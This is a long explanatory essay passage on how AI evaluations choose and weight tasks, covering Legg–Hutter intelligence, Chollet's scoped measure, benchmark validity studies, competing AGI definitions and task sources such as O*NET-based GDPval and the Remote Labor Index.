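An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Legg and Hutter had to use unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and no uniform distribution over them exists. They chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. These weights make simple patterns common, so an agent that expects simple patterns will do well.

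This is a serious answer to the no free lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms do better than others once structured problems count for more than unstructured ones. The formula also gives sensible results in some simple cases. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and a fairly complicated one.

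Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition rather than a test, and nobody can calculate it exactly because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. A bigger drawback for practical work is that its weights almost ignore complex environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. A company takeover with a folder full of contracts would surely take thousands of bits to describe, so an agent could fail at every such task without visibly lowering its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

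The choice of reference machine also affects the weights. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Switching machines lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator between them, which is a fixed number of bits and harmless for many purposes in computer science. But in this measure the program's length is in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, easily enough to reorder the agents. Legg and Hutter say their measure is objective and depends on no subjective criteria, but in the same discussion they admit that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machine is simple.

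*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. It uses a slightly different version of the measure to score AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. In one environment, an agent that starts with the action AIXI would take gets no reward from then on, and an agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the measure already includes it. Another reference machine can give it 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

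The choice of reference machine can also raise an agent's score. Leike and Hutter show that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Even an agent that does nothing can be rated almost perfectly intelligent. Their construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and cuts off all reward as soon as it deviates.

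Nobody would seriously propose these machines, and Leike and Hutter say that people should consider them unnatural. So the result doesn't show that two reasonable machines would give very different results for real systems, and Legg and Hutter's guess that the results would mostly agree may be right. But we lack a principle for telling natural machines from rigged ones. An earlier attempt to find the most natural machine failed because the calculation it relied on has no solution. We could allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". That is perhaps too strong, since the measure does limit what a reasonable person could say about very simple agents, but its weights still depend on somebody's choice of machine.

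### Restricting the scope to human tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks the search for a universal measure of intelligence is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence with physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball would correlate, so it would make sense to talk about general fitness. But a very fit person still can't survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies are general only relative to the range of things people do on Earth.

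Chollet argues that human minds are also better suited to some tasks than others. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. The two problems look equally natural as mathematics, but only finding a short route is part of ordinary life. Chollet therefore wants evaluators to begin by stating a scope, and for general intelligence he chooses the tasks and domains within human experience. Within that scope, he would measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, since developers can achieve high skill on a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

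This excludes the noise problems in the no free lunch theorems and the rigged worlds in Leike and Hutter's proofs, because no one has ever had to deal with either. It also fits people's reasons for testing AI systems better than a sum over all simulable worlds does. The drawback is that the measure is explicitly about human concerns. Chollet accepts this and says the value of one scope compared with another is "entirely subjective".

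Limiting the scope to tasks within human experience also leaves most of an evaluator's decisions open. Coding and writing both qualify, so the limit doesn't settle whether A or B is better. It is also unclear which tasks count as human. No person could read a million archived documents in a week, but many people would like an AI system to do it. That is a human task if the term covers any work people want done, but not if it covers only work people can do themselves.

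### What IQ tests and benchmarks have in common

If neither mathematics nor human experience determines the weights, people choose them. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that choosing tasks and weights for AI benchmarks is partly an ethical decision, and that the history of IQ testing shows how.

Their argument begins with the word "intelligence". Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes something and evaluates it. For example, calling someone open-minded describes how they tend to respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Calling someone intelligent likewise describes what they can do and expresses approval. To decide which abilities count as intelligence, researchers have to decide which abilities deserve that approval, and cultures disagree about this, as do experts within a single culture.

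The uses of intelligence tests have influenced the choice of tasks and weights from the start. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. A modern test may combine up to 15 tasks, such as finding what two words have in common, solving visual puzzles and repeating a string of digits. Some researchers hope to avoid disputes over which tasks to include by studying only the common factor behind the scores, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this leaves the boundaries of all the narrower abilities unsettled.

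An AI benchmark has a list of tasks, a way of scoring each one, and often a rule for combining the scores into a ranking. SuperGLUE averages scores on eight language tasks to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding. HELM, a later and broader evaluation, includes a test of whether models can detect toxic language. It presents its choice of tasks as a decision about what matters to society, and it states what was left out. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that building SuperGLUE required the same kind of judgement, and that HELM differs in being open about it.

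The argument is easier to assess as three separate claims: that evaluators can't avoid choosing, that their choices make a difference, and that those choices express a judgement about what is worth doing.

The case that choice is unavoidable is very strong. It applies to anyone who wants an overall comparison of systems whose ranking changes from task to task, even with an unlimited budget. Reporting the scores separately avoids choosing weights, but someone still has to decide which scores to publish.

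The choice of tasks and weights matters more in some cases than in others. *The Benchmark Lottery* found that different subsets of the same tasks can rank models differently. In other cases, a ranking stays the same despite large changes. For Gemini 4 Argon to match Claude Fable 5.2 in the Vals Index, the weight of Harvey's benchmark would have to rise from 3.9% to about 14%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. A law firm might well give it that much weight, but a general reader probably wouldn't.

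The claim about worth needs the most care because it doesn't follow from the other two. Raji and colleagues complained that the makers of broad benchmarks often pick tasks for convenience. A designer who reuses a dataset because it is free has made a choice that may have large effects, but has not judged that its tasks matter more than others. Similarly, the Vals Index went three months without law tasks, but this was not a judgment about the value of legal work.

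A judgement of worth usually enters when someone names a score or puts it to use. A designer who calls a convenient set of tasks a measure of general language understanding tells readers that these tasks are the ones that matter for understanding language. Weighting tasks by economic output is also a judgement, because it gives no weight to unpaid work such as looking after a sick parent. The judgement need not be moral. A researcher may choose a task purely because it would help decide between two theories. But Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li are right to recommend that designers think about the values involved and write them down, which is equally useful whether or not a designer had already considered the question.

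### Predictive power as a replacement for judgement

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that evaluators should use data to choose tasks and weights. They could keep the tasks that best predict how well a system performs in real use, and weight each task by how much it adds to the prediction. They would drop any task that predicts nothing, even if the designers like it. This would remove much of the arbitrary choice, and other people could check the result.

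Even weights fitted to data depend on what the evaluator wants the tasks to predict. Suppose that a software company and a newspaper each try many AI systems, record how useful each one is, and fit weights to the results. The company finds that coding should have 80% of the weight, and the newspaper finds that it should have 20%. System A then beats system B by 82 to 64 with the company's weights but loses by 76 to 58 with the newspaper's. Both sets of weights may correctly predict how useful a system is to the organization that fitted them.

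IQ researchers also had to judge which outcomes matter. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who held that a mental test is valid if it improves prediction of performance in "a larger, more important sphere of activity". Data can show that a test improves prediction, but not that the activity is important. Researchers defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and occupation, which they look at because people care about them. Chollet makes the same observation about psychological testing in general.

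So if we weight tasks by how well they predict an outcome, we still have to choose the outcome. This is a considerable improvement, because people can argue about one outcome more easily than about 15 separate weights, and once they agree on it, evidence can show that a weight is wrong. A single firm may have little left to dispute, because its business determines which outcome it wants. A contract lawyer, for example, can work out how much contract review matters to their own work. The difficulty remains for a public leaderboard or a government, because the people it serves want different and sometimes conflicting outcomes.

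### Objective results from value-laden choices

Another reply is that the values behind the choice of a test don't have to affect its results. A doctor measures blood pressure because health matters to people, but the reading doesn't depend on how much the doctor cares. Similarly, once Harvey had fixed the test items and Vals AI had fixed the graders and the scoring rule, someone who sees no value in legal work could reproduce Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.1%.

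Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely agree. They say that ethical values should inform the background decisions about tasks, standards of validity and a benchmark's effects on later research. After that, people should judge the research only on considerations that bear on truth. So a designer who dislikes a company may not drop the items its model passes. On this view, a reader who rejects the weights can still trust the scores.

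One of those background decisions, how much evidence is enough, comes up again when someone acts on a result. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the standard should be higher where mistakes would do more harm. A hospital should want stronger evidence before letting an agent order medicines than before letting it draft the staff newsletter, even if the measured error rates are identical.

The reply supports only the claim that A scores 76.7 on an index with two coding tasks and one writing task, which anyone can check by running the tests and doing the arithmetic. People often want it to support the claim that A is the more capable system too, but for that the evaluator needs a reason to give coding twice the weight of writing, and the reason has to come from what somebody wants the system to do.

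## Deciding what the evaluation is for, and who decides

A law firm considering buying an AI system needs to know how well the system reviews contracts. A government worried about sabotage needs to know whether the same system could help someone attack a power grid. Neither would learn much from the other's test, so evaluators should decide what the result is for before choosing tasks.

### Five purposes

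The table covers five common purposes. The *target domain* is the part of all possible work about which the evaluation should support conclusions.

| Purpose | Decision | Target domain | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Which system to buy, and for which jobs | The buyer's own work, with its own files, tools and staff | Relying on a system that fails at that work |
| Tracking progress | Whether AI is improving, and how fast | A fixed set of tasks, run the same way each time | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the systems |
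| Forecasting effects on work | Where to hire, invest or retrain people | Everything people do in the occupations concerned | Judging a whole job by the few tasks that are easy to test |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Release, restrict or delay | Harmful things the model could do or help someone do | Missing a serious danger |
| Steering research | What to work on next | The abilities that researchers want to improve | Spending years raising a score without improving the ability |

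The right test for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the model's scores on four benchmarks: 97.6% on very hard mathematics, 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. A company that wants to automate its invoices should give the office score more weight than the other three, and a trial on its own invoices more weight still. The mathematics benchmark is of little use to researchers who want to improve the model, because it gives them few failures to study.

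A forecaster needs to know what a model can do and how reliably it can do it. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Astra can work independently on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so a forecaster who relied on the 12-hour figure would probably predict too much change too soon.

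The conditions of a test matter as much as its tasks for tracking progress. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's makers use for every developer's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Someone comparing Astra with other models should use the first score. A buyer who will run Astra with such an adapter may reasonably care more about the second.

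These scores provide little evidence about whether Astra was safe to release. Testing it on a random sample of user requests would not help much either, because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Safety testers therefore search for problems deliberately, usually starting from threat models, which are specific accounts of who might cause harm and how.

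A release decision needs a demanding test because worse mistakes call for stronger evidence. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 99 times as much damage as needlessly delaying a safe one. Delay is then better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%, so a test that can only show the model is "probably safe" is nearly useless. Nobody knows the real ratio for a new model, but evaluators who have to state one will at least notice if their test is too weak for the decision.

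### From the claim to the task

People who write school and university exams have a procedure, called evidence-centred design, for getting from a purpose to a set of questions. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts it for AI benchmarks. The designer starts with what users want to conclude from the scores, works out what evidence would support that conclusion, and only then looks for tasks that would produce that evidence.

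Suppose a law firm wants an agent to make the first pass over contracts that the other side has drafted. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. State the intended use: which systems to test, who will use the results, and how. Here the firm's partners want to decide whether a lawyer can work from the agent's memo without rereading the whole contract.
2. Define the capability. The partners need the agent to find every important departure from the firm's rules, including protections that the other side has left out.
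3. Choose content that produces evidence of that capability. Some of the test contracts must lack a clause that they ought to have.
4. Fix the conditions, such as the instructions and tools, so that they don't put some agents at a disadvantage.
5. Assemble the test from the available items, with enough of each kind. Two missing clauses in the whole test would reveal very little about omissions.
6. Decide how to score each memo and combine the scores. A plain average could let good results on obvious departures hide a failure to notice omissions, so the firm might report omissions separately.

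At every step after the first, Liu and colleagues ask the designer to describe the choice, give a reason for it and collect evidence that the reason is right. Their worksheet has 20 questions.

Deciding what an evaluation is for before choosing a dataset makes a practical difference. Suppose a law firm's partners worry most that an agent will overlook a missing clause in a contract. The yes-or-no questions in LegalBench each show a single clause, so they can't test for this. If the firm started from LegalBench because it was available, it could end up with a very precise score that doesn't measure that risk.

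Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to three well-known benchmarks and found that their makers described many choices but justified few. SuperGLUE's makers treated skills such as causal reasoning as obviously part of general language understanding, without explaining the connection. HELM's makers used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, to measure social bias among other things, although BoolQ wasn't designed to reveal bias. HELM's makers also left users to interpret the scores. HELM is unusually open about which tasks it includes, but that doesn't show the tasks were well chosen.

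Liu and colleagues studied a small sample of three benchmarks and relied only on the papers that introduced them. They also acknowledge that their procedure could be expensive and slow, and that designers might treat it as a form to fill in. A few days would be little time for a firm to spend on the questions before it hands its contract reviews to an AI. A student building a first benchmark might reasonably answer only some of them.

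### How often benchmark makers do this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a much larger review, suggests that the problems are common. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches, screening by a language model and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark's makers said they were measuring, how they chose the items and what evidence they gave that the test worked.

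Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. But nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a stated, widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get.

Test questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on the exam doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

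Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded, but coding errors are very unlikely to change the finding that most papers did not use such tests or estimates. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many evaluations from companies and more recent work.

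The review recorded what benchmark makers wrote. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked how the benchmarks behave by running 53 models on 56 of them. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree more with each other than with the ranking from a benchmark that measures something else.

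Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or whether a model refuses harmful requests, often produced model rankings that agreed weakly or not at all. Capability benchmarks tended not to separate the abilities they were meant to measure, since rankings agreed about as well between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as within each group. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did.

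One example that matters directly for release decisions is BBQ, a bias test that describes a social situation and asks a question the description doesn't answer, such as which of two gym-goers, a man or a woman, is strong. The right response is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may name the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, so a better score may mean that the model reasons better, not that it is fairer.

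Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several different things, and there is no reason to expect two good tests of different things to agree. This is still a problem for someone who must decide on a release and sees only one score labeled "bias".

### Tests that claim to cover everything

None of the five purposes requires a test of everything, but the idea of such a test is popular. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or test.

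Raji and colleagues had argued in 2021 that no benchmark could support such a claim. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that says it contains everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through its rooms, including one for carrots and one for things you find on a wall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Expanding a benchmark would not help, because any dataset is finite and comes from particular people in a particular place.

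To choose tasks for GLUE, a suite of language tests, its makers informally surveyed colleagues and received 30 proposals. They dropped many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats, which left tasks that researchers found interesting and could easily use. These tasks did not cover much of what people do with language, including most of pragmatics, the way meaning depends on the situation.

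The argument is very strong against the claim that a dataset stands for everything, but weaker against modest claims of generality. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model's skill carries over between the tasks it includes. They would expect a serious test of general ability to use tasks chosen systematically or based on a theory of the abilities in question. Researchers have since tried both approaches.

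Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades systems on how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Its levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman". It leaves out physical tasks, on the grounds that a system can be general without a body. It also ignores whether anyone uses the system, since legal or social obstacles may keep a capable one out of use. The framework provides a scale but no list of tasks, so two people could put the same model on different levels.

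Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, provide the list. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To find out what that involves, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. They adapt it into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

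- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nothing for storing new memories.

The theory does not determine how many domains there should be, and the score depends on the number. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If memory were a single domain among eight, GPT-5 would score about 65% with the same abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their weights are one of many reasonable options and that the total could mislead, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything new counts as generally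 intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide the complete absence of another.

The definition also deliberately omits some abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that it drops six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier list of 16 that included touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. They omit specialized job skills because their subject is human-level AI, not AI that could run an economy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a less obvious gap. The definition excludes autonomous action and doesn't state whether success counts if a person has to prompt the system. That would matter a great deal to a company that hopes to have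 a system work on a project unattended for a week.

In March 2026, DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor to its own earlier framework. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and list ten abilities, but the lists differ. The new list treats social cognition as a separate ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains. The new list also includes attention and metacognition (knowing what one knows). It omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware and networks, though Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it.

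They compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report the share of people it beats on each ability, with no overall score. They leave out creativity because people disagree about what makes an output good. They also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks, because these need a separate study. They found large gaps in the existing tests for several abilities on the list, including learning and attention.

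So two teams that started from research on human minds disagree about whether speed belongs on the list. A theory makes the choice of tasks less arbitrary and gives critics something specific to dispute, but people still have to choose, and the theory doesn't connect the abilities to any of the five purposes. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how weakness in one ability affects practical work, and that nobody should deploy a system without testing it on the actual job. For now, their profiles are most useful for guiding research.

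Other definitions of AGI are based on work. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He admits that this definition excludes most actual jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

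### Who decides

吴 observes that OpenAI's definition fits the products it has been building. This need not be cynical, since a company that believes in a goal will define it and work towards it. But developers benefit from tests that make their systems look good. DeepMind, for example, belongs to a company that sells AI. Burnell and colleagues ask for secret test items and independent audits, which would address part of the problem. An auditor can catch a developer that trains on the answers, but will not usually object that the developer chose the wrong abilities to test.

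Commercial testers evaluate models for other customers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how, in an earlier version of its main index, the company replaced knowledge tests that models had largely mastered with harder business tests. The change suits companies choosing a product, but it makes scores from before and after harder to compare. The company has a separate Safety Index, which measures how models handle harmful requests (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

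Governments can use a test to create interest in a technology they want. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards agency NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998, to attract researchers to a technology the Department of Defense was interested in. The people whose faces such systems would later scan had no comparable way to set a challenge.

The choice of who selects the tasks can clearly change what a benchmark contains. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, came from the United States, and about 1% each came from China and India. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of ordinary things such as weddings and spices. Different models would not necessarily have scored highest, though, because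 a model that is better at recognizing one kind of wedding may also be better at recognizing the other.

Aspen Institute's *Community-Aligned A.I. Benchmarks* argues that benchmarks should measure what the public wants AI to be and do. Most attempts to involve more people have not gone that far. GLUE's makers asked only fellow researchers. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, launched a public contest to build tests for DeepMind's framework, but DeepMind had already chosen the ten abilities to test, so contestants could influence only the test items. Surveys can reach people who would never enter such a contest. One called WORKBank asked workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over, but their answers would still have to be turned into a benchmark.

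Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, used survey answers differently. Her World Values Benchmark puts questions from an international survey to a model and compares its answers with those of people in different countries. The model's answers about whether it would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. The benchmark therefore shows whose values the model's answers resemble, rather than giving a single verdict on its values. However, the survey respondents had no say in the test.

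Participation costs money and takes time, and models change quickly. That is a good reason not to consult the public about every test item. But priorities change more slowly than models, so one consultation about the target domain could serve several rounds of testing. A firm choosing software for its own lawyers can ask them directly.

Getting a representative group is harder. Volunteers tend to have spare time and strong opinions. Even a random sample can leave out people with unusual needs. If one person in a thousand has a rare disease, a panel of 200 will probably include none of them. An evaluator who wants those patients' views has to seek them out, and then decide how much weight to give such a small group.

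Critics also object that most people lack the expertise to design tests, which is true for some of the work. Patients generally can't write the marking criteria for a question about drug doses, but they know whether they understood an explanation of side effects, which a panel of pharmacists might not think to test. Experts also overlook things. HELM measures racial bias partly by counting names linked to White, Hispanic and Asian people, and Liu and colleagues found little justification for using those three groups. Someone from another group would probably have asked about that choice early on.

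A sensible approach would be to let the people affected say what matters and have specialists turn that into tasks. The people affected will not always agree. Nurses may want an agent that cuts paperwork, while hospital managers want one that shortens patients' stays. An evaluator can then report a separate result for each group's tasks. If the decision requires a single answer, the evaluator can instead choose between the groups' tasks and publish who made the choice and why.

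## Where the list of candidate tasks comes from

After choosing a target domain, an evaluator needs a list of tasks to draw from, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*. Nobody keeps a register of tasks, so evaluators mostly adapt lists that other people made for other purposes, such as a government's catalogue of jobs or a freelance website's menu of services. Their tests therefore have the same gaps as those lists.

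### Labour statistics

OpenAI used government statistics about paid work to build GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the designers started from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, because it is a key economic indicator.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose roughly five occupations, taking those with the highest total pay among the ones that people do mostly on a computer. They had a language model label each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn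 about $3 trillion a year.

Both rules favour size. An occupation with a million workers earning $50,000 each has a total wage bill of $50 billion, while one with 10,000 workers earning $300,000 each has a wage bill of $3 billion, so the larger occupation is selected before the better-paid one. The nine sectors do not include agriculture, construction or transport.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, for a total of 1,320. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work that takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the human's without being told which is which, although Grok's work sometimes included its name. In the original results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human's on 47.6% of the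 220 public tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three such benchmarks for Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

GDPval's coverage of work depends on how finely the work is divided. Its public tasks involve 71% of the skills that O*NET lists and 63% of its broad work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks (14%) that Patwardhan and colleagues compared them with. They say they left out manual work, communication between people, and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The requests are also unusually complete. When the team cut them to 42% of their length on average, so that the model had to infer more of the context, GPT-5 did worse.

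Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) also start from O*NET in *Agents' Last Exam*, but they reject ranking by economic size. They had a language model screen the catalogue's 1,016 entries for work whose main product can be made at a computer and checked by someone else. That left 117 occupations, which they grouped by type of work into 51 fields. They added four fields of newer work that the official classification, last revised in 2018, does not cover. The 55 fields range from protein design to animation, and each has at least one task, whatever its share of the economy.

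More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark. Most items are projects they had already completed in their jobs, typically over days or weeks. By June 2026 the collection had 1,490 items, 323 of them still awaiting final checks. An item has to match professional practice, take an expert substantial time, and have a result that can be scored reliably, preferably by a program. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They would accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. So the benchmark includes many creative professions but tends to leave out work where nobody knows in advance what the result should look like.

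Sun and colleagues drew up a list of 55 fields and report that their benchmark covers all of them, while GDPval covers 16. The comparison is useful for finding gaps, but because the list is their own, their benchmark was almost certain to cover every field on it. By the same count, MMLU covers 26 fields, more than GDPval, although it consists of exam questions rather than the work done in those fields.

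Other teams have used labour statistics with different filters. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, keeping only work that a language model can do in text. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) set its tasks in a simulated software company and excluded registered nurses because their work is so physical. GDPval includes nursing, but only the part done at a computer. *JobBench* (2026) chose 35 occupations that combine high economic exposure with high "automation desire", meaning that people would like AI to take the work over. Evaluators who start from a list of occupations therefore still have to decide whether work matters because employers spend a lot on it, because it belongs to an established profession, or because people would like to stop doing it.

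### Paid freelance work

O*NET describes what workers do over months and years in a job, so it is a poor guide to work that clients buy one project at a time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that even O*NET's most detailed list of activities includes entries as general as "Read materials to determine needed actions". A benchmark could cover that activity without covering much freelance work. The paper's own benchmark used the 64 categories of Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

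They paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After filtering they had 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories, with a few from elsewhere. On average, the projects had taken people 28.9 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the majority say yes.

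The Remote Labor Index's source of tasks has an advantage over GDPval's. Brand and Burnham note that most of the Index's projects are jobs that somebody wanted done, whereas experts devised GDPval's tasks for the benchmark. But the projects are not a random sample of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Evaluators also have to be able to view the result in a web browser. Brand and Burnham think this is why so much of the benchmark is video, 3D models and other multimedia.

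Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would provide little information. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress on hard tasks, but it lowers the automation rate. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has a rate of 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. If the benchmark had 60 more projects, all in writing, and Fable 5 completed 80% of them, its rate would be about 29%. Because of this exclusion, 15.8% would underestimate the share of all remote work that AI can do, although including the excluded work with clients and teams might lower the figure.

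The choice of frame also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 nearly tie on Agents' Last Exam, fully passing 24.0% and 22.0% of the tested items. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scores 15.8%, two and a half times GPT-5.5's 6.3%. In both tests, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex software and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 a larger budget because it costs more to run, and added a second agent to criticize the work, so the projects may not explain all of Fable 5's lead.

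Even general findings about AI may hold only for one list of candidate tasks. METR's time horizon relies on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, which fits software tasks fairly well. But in the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Models can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet they can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

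### Records of what people already ask for

AI companies can list the tasks that users ask their models to do, using records of requests that no labour ministry has. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the O*NET task they most resemble. In the first report, published in February 2025, software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. An evaluator could draw test items in the same proportions and measure how well a model does what its users currently want.

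*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, draws all its tasks from real requests that people made in their personal lives. Occupational catalogues have no obvious place for such requests, and sorting conversations by O*NET task can make them seem more work-related than they are.

This approach treats each request as a task and gives priority to whatever users ask for most. That makes sense for a company improving a product, but it leaves out people who don't use the product and anything users don't think to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues regard adoption data as a lagging indicator, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They wanted GDPval to include work in which few people use AI yet.

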